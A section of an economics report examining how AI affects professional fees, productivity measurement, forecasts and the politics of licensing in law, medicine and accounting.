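In the example from the section on law, the price of a job fell 2%, from $10,000 to $9,810, as the hours dropped from ten to nine and the hourly rate rose 9%. A price index that follows hourly rates would rise by 9%, and adjusting $9,810 for that increase gives $9,000. Measured legal output would therefore fall by 10%, even though the client got the same job. Since hours also fell by 10%, measured output per hour would stay the same, when it actually rose by 11%.

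The US price index for legal services appears to work much like this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles it, says that law firms usually change their billing rates once a year and that the index therefore represents annual rate increases. It still moves when the market changes. Legal inflation averaged 4.6% a year from 2002 to 2008 and 3.0% from 2009 to 2018, after the financial crisis led companies to cut spending on outside lawyers. The part of the index covering work for businesses rose 9% between December 2025 and April 2026, according to FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry*, as firms introduced their new rates for the year.

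Hourly rates need not cause this error. For management consultants, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks the price of a fixed job and records a lower price if that job takes fewer hours. The same method would capture AI savings in law if firms reported the reduced hours. If a firm updated only its rates in the survey and left last year's hours unchanged, the savings would be missed.

The output figures for law are odd enough to give reason for this concern. Law firms' revenue rose about 10% in 2025, judging by the previous year's figures in FRED's *Total Revenue for 5411*. Yet FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* shows the industry's real value added (its revenue minus what it buys from other firms, adjusted for prices) falling by 0.8%. In 2024, value added before the price adjustment grew 8%, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, but real value added did not grow, so statisticians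 attributed almost all of the increase to higher prices. If the price index follows hourly rates, these figures miss extra work done within the same hour, as do the estimates by Zhang and colleagues in the previous section.

Most of this error would cancel out in GDP because businesses buy most legal work. They paid about $295 billion of lawyers' $446 billion in revenue in 2025, according to FRED's *Revenue from Businesses for 5411*. When the legal price index rises too fast, law firms look less productive and their business clients look more productive, because the clients seem to use less legal work to make the same goods. Only the error on the remaining third of revenue, much of it from households, affects GDP. If the index overstated legal inflation by five percentage points in one year, measured GDP growth would be about 0.02 points too low.

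Errors in medicine would probably go in the opposite direction, and they would not cancel, because patients are the final buyers. Official price indexes have followed the price of each medical service rather than the cost of treating a condition, as happened with cataract surgery. If an AI-written note moves a visit up one billing level, the extra money counts as more medical care because the price of each level has not changed. Hardiman reports that spending on physician and clinical services grew 6.1% in 2024 after inflation. Before inflation it grew about 8%, so statisticians attributed roughly three quarters of the growth to volume.

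If every American doctor billed 3% more per visit, as the UCSF doctors with AI scribes did, and provided no more care, measured output would rise once, by about $25 billion, or 0.08% of GDP. This increase would not be real, even if hospitals are right that their old bills were too low, because patients were already getting that care.

### Forecasts and what they assume about prices

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, who first circulated it in 2024. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he applied Hulten's theorem to the share of tasks that AI affects and the average cost it saves on them. He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 0.66% over ten years, or by 0.53% on a more cautious calculation. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises his reasons, which are that firms can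 profitably automate only a limited share of tasks and that most of the evidence on savings comes from tasks that are relatively easy for AI.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines why Acemoglu's estimate is so far below those of his colleagues. The inputs explain much of the gap. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach in 2024 with different empirical choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. AI models have also improved greatly since the studies that Acemoglu relied on, so the savings he assumed are now probably too small.

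*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates that input with experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Tasks took 8% less time with each year of progress in AI models. The forecast multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9%) by the projected productivity gain on those tasks (175.1%) and by labour's share of costs (57%), giving an overall productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

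That figure is too high because it treats a 175% productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for each task. Using 64% instead lowers the estimate to about 7%, which is still more than ten times Acemoglu's figure and assumes that firms automate every exposed task within the decade.

#### Slow tasks

Hulten's theorem treats each saving separately, while other models account for how tasks depend on one another. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could explode if AI automated everything, including research, but that otherwise the sectors that are hard to improve would hold growth back. For example, a trial needs both a brief and a hearing, and writing the brief a thousand times faster does not shorten the hearing.

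Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify this idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. In their model, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so plentiful output of one task cannot make up for a shortage of another. They call the slow tasks "weak links". In their simulation, fitted to past automation, growth speeds up for at least 75 years and reaches 5% a year or more, but output is only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060.

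In Jones and Tonetti's model, the long-run outcome depends on whether some tasks always need people. If none do, income becomes infinite in finite time, and if a few do, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. The two paths look very similar for the next 75 years, so a forecaster doesn't need to settle that question first. The numbers are provisional, partly because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks each industry had automated. The model is also fitted to the past, so it would miss a sudden break in the pace of automation.

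In these models, the slow tasks get more expensive relative to everything else even when every seller is a price-taker. High fees for a lawyer's time in court could therefore reflect cost disease rather than lawyers keeping the savings from automation. In US government projections summarised by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, medical prices rise faster than general inflation for the rest of the decade, and health care reaches 20.6% of GDP by 2034. At that size, a 15% saving in health care would be worth 3.1% of GDP instead of 2.8%.

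Jones and Tonetti also argue that a firm switches a task from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing at first and the gains come later as the machines improve. If professional work followed this pattern, firms would have little savings to pass on to clients in the first years of AI. Legal drafting doesn't fit the pattern well, because a monthly subscription that costs less than an hour of a lawyer's time can save many hours a month.

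#### Fast growth and AI sold at cost

Forecasts of very fast growth assume that AI will take over the slow tasks as well. Jones and Tonetti list several such papers from 2020 to 2025, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that many of these models ignore the cost of checking, and that growth is limited by the cost of having people verify work rather than the cost of having machines do it. This description fits professional services well because a professional has a duty to sign the work.

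*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* sets the price of AI equal to its unit cost in its main version. As AI becomes more productive, its price falls, and so do the wages of the workers it replaces, such as legal clerks. The model treats doctors as neither replaced by AI nor needed to build it, and their wages rise in line with GDP. An hour with a doctor therefore becomes more expensive compared with an hour of clerical work, even though nobody has market power. With the monopoly supplier described earlier, firms adopt less AI and total output is lower.

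| Forecast | Predicted gain | Assumption that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.5–0.7% over ten years | Firms automate few tasks, with modest savings |
| Aghion and Bunel | About 7% over ten years | More tasks and larger savings |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | About 20% over ten years (7% if recalculated as cost savings) | Firms automate every exposed task |
| Jones and Tonetti | 4% by 2040, 19% by 2060 | Slow tasks hold back the rest |

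The forecasts differ by a factor of about 30, mostly because they assume firms will automate different numbers of tasks and save different amounts on each. None of them assumes that professionals can keep their fees high. The example of the town suggests that adding this assumption would change the forecasts far less than the choices in the last column do, unless the freed hours were wasted.

### Andreessen's two economies

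The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a much bolder forecast in March 2023, that AI would not cause unemployment because the law keeps technology from disrupting much of the economy (Mollman 2023, *Marc Andreessen*, Fortune). Of less regulated sectors, he wrote that technology "whips through them, pushing down prices and raising quality every year." He argued that prices elsewhere keep rising, and he expected a world in which a television covering a whole wall costs $100 and a four-year degree costs $1 million. According to Wood From Eden's *Everybody wants a piece of Marc Andreessen*, a commentary that agrees with him, his evidence was a chart of price changes in a dozen sectors, which he divided into "two different economies".

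His prediction about prices has held up fairly well for audits and for lawyers' hourly rates. But regulation is a poor guide to which prices fall. Online share commissions and surgeons' cataract fees fell a lot under heavy regulation, while estate agents' percentage commission barely moved even though the trade was easy to enter. A chart of prices by sector also cannot separate the effect of regulation from cost disease, because teaching and nursing would get more expensive relative to televisions under any rules.

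The prediction about jobs does not follow from the prediction about prices, and the two often conflict. Suppose the $200 saving in the town is all labour and each set of accounts now takes 20% fewer hours. At an unchanged price, clients still buy 10,000 sets, so the town needs 20% less accounting work. At $800 they buy 12,500 sets, which takes as much work as before. High prices can therefore protect owners' incomes while staff lose their jobs. The study of audit firms by Fedyk and colleagues fits this pattern, since staff numbers fell much further than fees.

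Rules that require a person's time, such as the Illinois therapy law, do protect jobs. Escalating lawsuits also keep lawyers busy, whatever the rules on who may practise, though the work may be worth nothing to the two sides combined.

Andreessen's firm now makes a different case. a16z's *The AI job apocalypse is a complete fantasy* argues that human wants are not fixed, so productivity gains should raise the demand for labour. The firm invests in AI companies, but the reasoning is standard economics and doesn't depend on regulators blocking anything. The argument is strongest when prices fall and clients buy more. When firms keep the savings, new jobs have to come from what their owners spend the profits on, and those jobs may be in a different trade or city from the ones accountants lost.

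## Political responses from professions, clients and governments

An accountant who loses a job to AI notices at once, but a client whose fee stays the same may never learn that the work now costs less to do. If jobs go before prices fall, some people will have a clear grievance before many others have benefited. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that small groups with a lot at stake usually organise better than large groups whose members each have little to gain.

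Suppose a state has ten million residents and 3,000 law firm partners, and AI lets the firms do without 1,000 staff who each earn $60,000 a year. The firms save $60 million a year.

| Who gets the saving | Average resident | Average partner | Each of the 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | Gains $6 a year | No change | Loses a $60,000 job |
| Firms | No change | Gains $20,000 a year | Loses a $60,000 job |

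Few residents will write to a legislator about $6. The staff have reason to oppose AI in both cases. The partners have reason to support it if they keep the saving, but only while nobody can sell the same service without them.

The job losses in this example are still largely a forecast. PwC is hiring fewer junior accountants, but American law firms were adding lawyers in 2025. Most political activity in 2025 and 2026 was therefore about what AI might do to professionals.

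### Doctors and lawyers defend their field

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants doctors to use AI and to stop AI from replacing them. Doctors' use of AI at work has roughly doubled since 2023, according to *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* in the urgent-care journal JUCM. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates adopted policies that treat AI as an assistant, not an independent decision-maker, according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. State associations had pushed in the same direction. The Texas Medical Association adopted a policy against AI that diagnoses or prescribes independently, then asked its delegates to take the idea to the AMA, according to its article *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*.

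The American Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026) reprints the association's policy calling for a "qualified human" in most medical decisions that involve AI. The policy defines that person as a licensed doctor who could provide the same service without AI. A nurse practitioner with excellent software would not qualify for work that only doctors are trained to do, so the policy rules out the change David Autor hopes for, in which AI lets less trained people do expert work. Patients or insurers would still have to pay for the doctor's time.

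Delegates at the same meeting also opposed calling doctors "providers" and objected to corporate control of medical practices, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. Doctors were defending their field against nurses and investors long before AI could diagnose disease. The AI policies may partly extend that effort, though they may also reflect sincere concern for patients. Motives are hard to observe, so it is more useful to ask whether a rule protects anyone.

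Lawyers' organisations have been less united. The most ambitious bill of the period was New York's S7263, which would let people sue the operator of a chatbot that gave them harmful professional advice. A New York State Bar Association committee, speaking only for itself, backed the bill in *Memorandum in Support* (2026). The bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" licensed professionals, but according to the law firm Dechert, its text would bar "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws forbid an unlicensed person to give. The operator could be liable even if the chatbot clearly stated that it was not a lawyer.

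Kristen Gonzalez, the state senator who sponsored the bill, argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026) that the law should hold chatbots to the same standard as people. Someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill commits a crime, and she thinks a chatbot's victims should at least be able to claim damages. This is a strong argument against chatbots that claim to hold a licence, but a weaker one against chatbots that only give advice. A person can study, pass an exam and then give the same advice legally, but software has no way to qualify, so holding it to the same standard amounts to banning it from giving that advice.

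Opponents of the New York bill made a similar point. The Business Council of New York State supports the aim of stopping fraud but warns in *Liability for AI Chatbots Impersonating Licensed Professional* that the bill could restrict AI that licensed professionals use themselves. Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, reports that a trade association of more than 1,200 technology companies expected the bill to lead to frivolous lawsuits. Nicastro (2026) makes his accusation in his title, *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition*. The technology companies have as much commercial interest in the outcome as lawyers do.

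The effect on price could be large even if few people sued. If one legal answer in 100,000 led to a claim, and each claim cost the operator $20,000 in damages and legal fees, claims would add 20 cents to the cost of every answer. That is trivial next to a lawyer's fee, but it might lead a free service that gives millions of answers to stop. *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that developers who only license their technology to others would be exempt. A legal aid charity that put a licensed chatbot on its website would therefore carry the risk instead of the company that built the model.

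S7263 passed its first Senate committee unanimously but did not become law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that it went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, at about the time the session ended. Dechert reports that a similar bill in Virginia did not get past committee. Legislators have been more willing to pass narrower rules about therapy and children. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) lists a bill, also sponsored by Gonzalez, against chatbots that simulate emotion or conduct unsupervised therapy with minors. Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in October. This evidence suggests that professions do not easily get broad protection from chatbots, even with a safety argument and committee support.

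### How strong is the safety case?

The best evidence of harm concerns the people least able to judge what a chatbot tells them. City & State refers to teenage suicides that followed troubling conversations with AI. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults. No court has yet ruled on those allegations, but the danger is serious enough to justify strict rules for children and people in crisis.

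The evidence about legal and business advice is mostly about errors that somebody caught. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of a fee of about A$440,000 to the Australian government because a report it had prepared with the help of AI cited academic work that did not exist. Professional oversight did not prevent either mistake, but a firm had put its name to the work, so the court and the client could hold someone responsible, which a chatbot user may not be able to do.

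Cases like these cannot show how often AI advice is wrong or whether people would do better without it. The advice should be compared with what the person would otherwise have done, which for many people is to get no help at all. A tenant who gets a flawed answer about an eviction may still be better off than one who misses the deadline for replying.

Regulators can also punish false claims without banning the service. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, ordered DoNotPay to stop claiming that its software "operates like a human lawyer". According to Dechert, the company also had to pay $193,000. Such an order protects people from believing they have hired a lawyer, while leaving them free to use cheap software that is accurately advertised.

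### Who should pay for AI's mistakes?

Doctors' organisations can oppose their own regulators when a rule makes AI risky for doctors to use. In 2026 Washington state's medical commission considered two statements. One confirmed that AI cannot hold a medical licence, and the American Medical Association (AMA) supported it. The other made doctors fully responsible for any harm from an AI tool, even one their employer forced them to use. According to the AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026), the association's chief executive, John Whyte, warned that this gave doctors a reason to use AI "as little as possible, or not at all."

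Doctors are generally liable only for careless mistakes, and the Washington proposal went further, which helps explain Whyte's argument. Suppose that out of 100,000 scans a radiologist misses four cancers when working alone, one of them through carelessness, and two when using AI. Patients are better off with AI, but under the proposal the radiologist is liable for two misses instead of one. If each claim costs $1 million, the liability doubles from $10 to $20 a scan, and the radiologist has a reason to avoid the safer method.

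The AMA wants the party best placed to prevent an error to be liable for it. For autonomous systems, it says that party is the developer, who should carry malpractice insurance. Doctronic already does this in its Utah pilot, where it insures the software that renews prescriptions. The AMA's view of liability would therefore suit autonomous AI quite well, even though its other policies would keep such AI out of medicine.

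### Payers and the public

Judging by political events, few members of the public have asked where the savings from AI went. The lawsuits against OpenAI and New York's new law concern harm and deception, not fees that failed to fall. This fits the prediction that people rarely organise over a price cut they never received, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that harm to children is more urgent than accountants' fees.

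In a Pew Research Center poll published in April 2025, 43% of American adults thought AI would harm them personally and 24% thought it would benefit them. The question did not mention prices, and people had many other reasons to worry, so the poll is weak evidence of what they expect professionals to charge. The Association of Corporate Counsel's survey suggests that company lawyers are better informed and somewhat more hopeful that AI will lower their costs.

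Demands for a share of the savings have come mainly from large buyers with staff who understand the work, such as the Wall Street banks and KPMG. Governments also buy a great deal of professional work, but they have put pressure on consultants for other reasons. The American government cut consulting contracts to reduce spending, and Australia got money back from Deloitte because of errors. A government that wanted the savings could ask bidders to state the hours they expect to need with and without AI, though the bidders would have the same reason as the banks' law firms to understate the difference.

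In health care, doctors and insurers are fighting over money, and both sides' use of AI is part of the dispute. Insurers can use AI to decide which treatments to pay for, which reduces their costs and may increase refusals. The AMA now opposes letting AI replace a doctor's review in these decisions and wants regular audits of the software. According to the Texas Medical Association, Texas has gone further. Under a law there, only a qualified person can decide that care is unnecessary, and the state's insurance department can audit insurers' algorithms.

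These rules protect patients against wrongful refusals that neither they nor their doctors could understand. They also limit how much insurers can save by automating, just as a duty to sign limits how cheap a legal document can become. Doctors are asking for a human check on insurers' AI, while insurers are paying less for visits they suspect doctors' AI has coded too generously.

AMA policy supports AI that reduces the overall cost of health care, but opposes making doctors bear the cost of buying and running AI without sufficient payment. Together, these positions imply that payers should contribute to the cost of the software and that the savings should come from somewhere other than doctors' fees. If AI scribes save doctors more than they cost, insurers have little reason to pay for them as well.

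### Reformers who want to open the market

Some proposals concern AI that prescribes drugs. A bill in the US House of Representatives, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would open the way for prescribing by AI that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. The Cicero Institute, a policy organisation in Texas, has written a model state law for an autonomous AI medical provider. A proposed AMA resolution from March 2026 cites both, and the Doctronic pilot, as reasons to write model laws against AI prescribing.

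Regulatory approval would make the service legal but not necessarily cheap. Suppose a company spends $20 million to get a prescribing system approved. It could recover that in a year by adding $2 to the price of each renewal if it handled ten million a year, but it would have to add $200 if it handled 100,000. Few companies could afford to enter, and the earlier theory suggests that two or three sellers would pass on only part of their savings. Regulators could reduce this problem by accepting evidence from one product when they assess similar ones.

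Some doctors support opening the field to AI. In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an opinion piece by Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and others. They argue that AI already "rivals or outperforms" doctors at five kinds of mental work, including diagnosis and choosing treatments, that autonomous AI will probably be ready for some real medical tasks by 2030, and that keeping a doctor in the loop may make results worse. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) presents their case alongside the AMA's reply, in which Whyte asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an emergency room to treat them with a language model.

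Whyte's example is a poor test of the claim. Chest pain in an emergency room calls for people who can examine a patient and act within minutes, while Emanuel and his co-authors were writing about mental tasks, many of which need no physical contact. Comparing patients' results with and without a doctor's review could test their claim about current performance. The 2030 date and their worry that doctors will lose skills by relying on AI are forecasts.

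If their claim holds up, the safety argument for supervision would become an argument against it. The AMA has begun to leave some room for that possibility. Under the framework for AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) that it published in October 2026, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026), in *AMA*. Software could in principle meet a standard based on evidence, but not a rule that only humans can hold a licence. The FDA was considering something similar in August, when it published a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices much as doctors are assessed.

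Other reformers would rather stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate left the ban out of its version. President Trump has since warned states not to regulate AI. Such a ban might block laws like Illinois's restriction on AI therapy, but it might not let software practise medicine or law, because the licensing laws that prevent this are much older than AI and also apply to people.

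Competition authorities have had some success against rules that professions write for themselves. The FTC took action against North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, after it told people without a dental licence to stop selling teeth whitening. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that such a board is not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. A board of lawyers that ordered a legal chatbot to shut down could face the same challenge. Professions have a reason to seek state legislation instead of relying on their own boards, because a law passed by a state legislature would not face that challenge.

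### How this differs from factory and office automation

Professionals can sometimes make it a crime for others to sell an automated version of their work. Factory workers could strike and bargain over new machines, but they could not outlaw the sale of machine-made shirts. Professionals sit on the boards that interpret licensing laws, and they write the ethics rules on fees. In American medicine, a committee of doctors also advises on prices. The AMA brings together more than 190 state and specialty societies, so it can respond to a proposal in Washington state while promoting model laws elsewhere.

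Professionals also differ from earlier targets of automation because, until recently, technology mostly raised their incomes. Software took over typing and filing while lawyers kept the legal work. Now that AI can do some of that work, lawyers have a reason to be wary of new office technology, which they used to welcome.

Licensing doesn't fully determine which professions win protection. Journalists need no licence in the United States, yet in 2026 New York's legislature passed a bill, which City & State calls "nation-leading", that would protect newsroom staff against replacement by AI. Many licensed professionals failed to get S7263 through the same legislature. A licence helps a profession defend the protection it already has, but it doesn't guarantee new protection. Existing protection can also be lost, as it was when English solicitors lost their monopoly on conveyancing.

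Londoño (2026), a critic at the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, writes in *New York's Wrong State of Mind for AI* that S7263 would have covered accountants too. But much bookkeeping and tax work needs no licence in most states, so a law that reserves licensed work for people would protect little of it. Auditors have less to fear, since a company cannot replace a required audit with a chatbot.

### Will keeping the savings make professionals support AI?

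If professionals keep the savings from AI, they will probably become more favourable to tools that help them, but not to products that replace them. Doctors keep most of the benefit from AI scribes under Medicare's price list, and their use of AI has grown quickly. However, the resolution against AI prescribing came from the AMA's section for doctors in private practice, who have the most to gain from lower costs because many own their practices. One doctor proposed it, so it is weak evidence of what the whole section thinks. It does show that owners who profit from AI may not welcome software that competes with them.

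Owners and staff of the same firm can disagree about AI. Suppose a law firm has ten partners and 30 junior lawyers, and each junior costs $200,000 a year and brings in $400,000. AI then lets 20 juniors do the work of 30.

| | Profit from juniors' work, per partner | Junior jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $600,000 | 30 |
| With AI, fees unchanged | $800,000 | 20 |
| With AI, clients get the whole saving | $600,000 | 20 |

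Partners gain only if fees stay up. Juniors lose ten jobs either way unless lower fees bring in more work, and keeping all 30 would take 50% more work. Juniors, unlike partners, therefore have a reason to prefer lower fees. But the 20 who remain now bring in $600,000 each, so they may be able to bargain for higher pay, and some will become partners. That may explain why a junior lawyer might dislike AI's effect on hiring but not campaign against it.

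There is more evidence of this conflict in medicine, where employers can impose AI on their doctors. The AMA opposes making AI use a condition of payment or a doctor's licence, and it wants an employer who requires a tool to accept liability for it. Hospitals could otherwise keep the money from extra visits while their doctors carried the risk. In law and accounting, an open split between partners and juniors has been forecast but has not yet happened. Hiring at firms like PwC has slowed, but people who never got a job offer are not represented in the professional body and are hard to organise.
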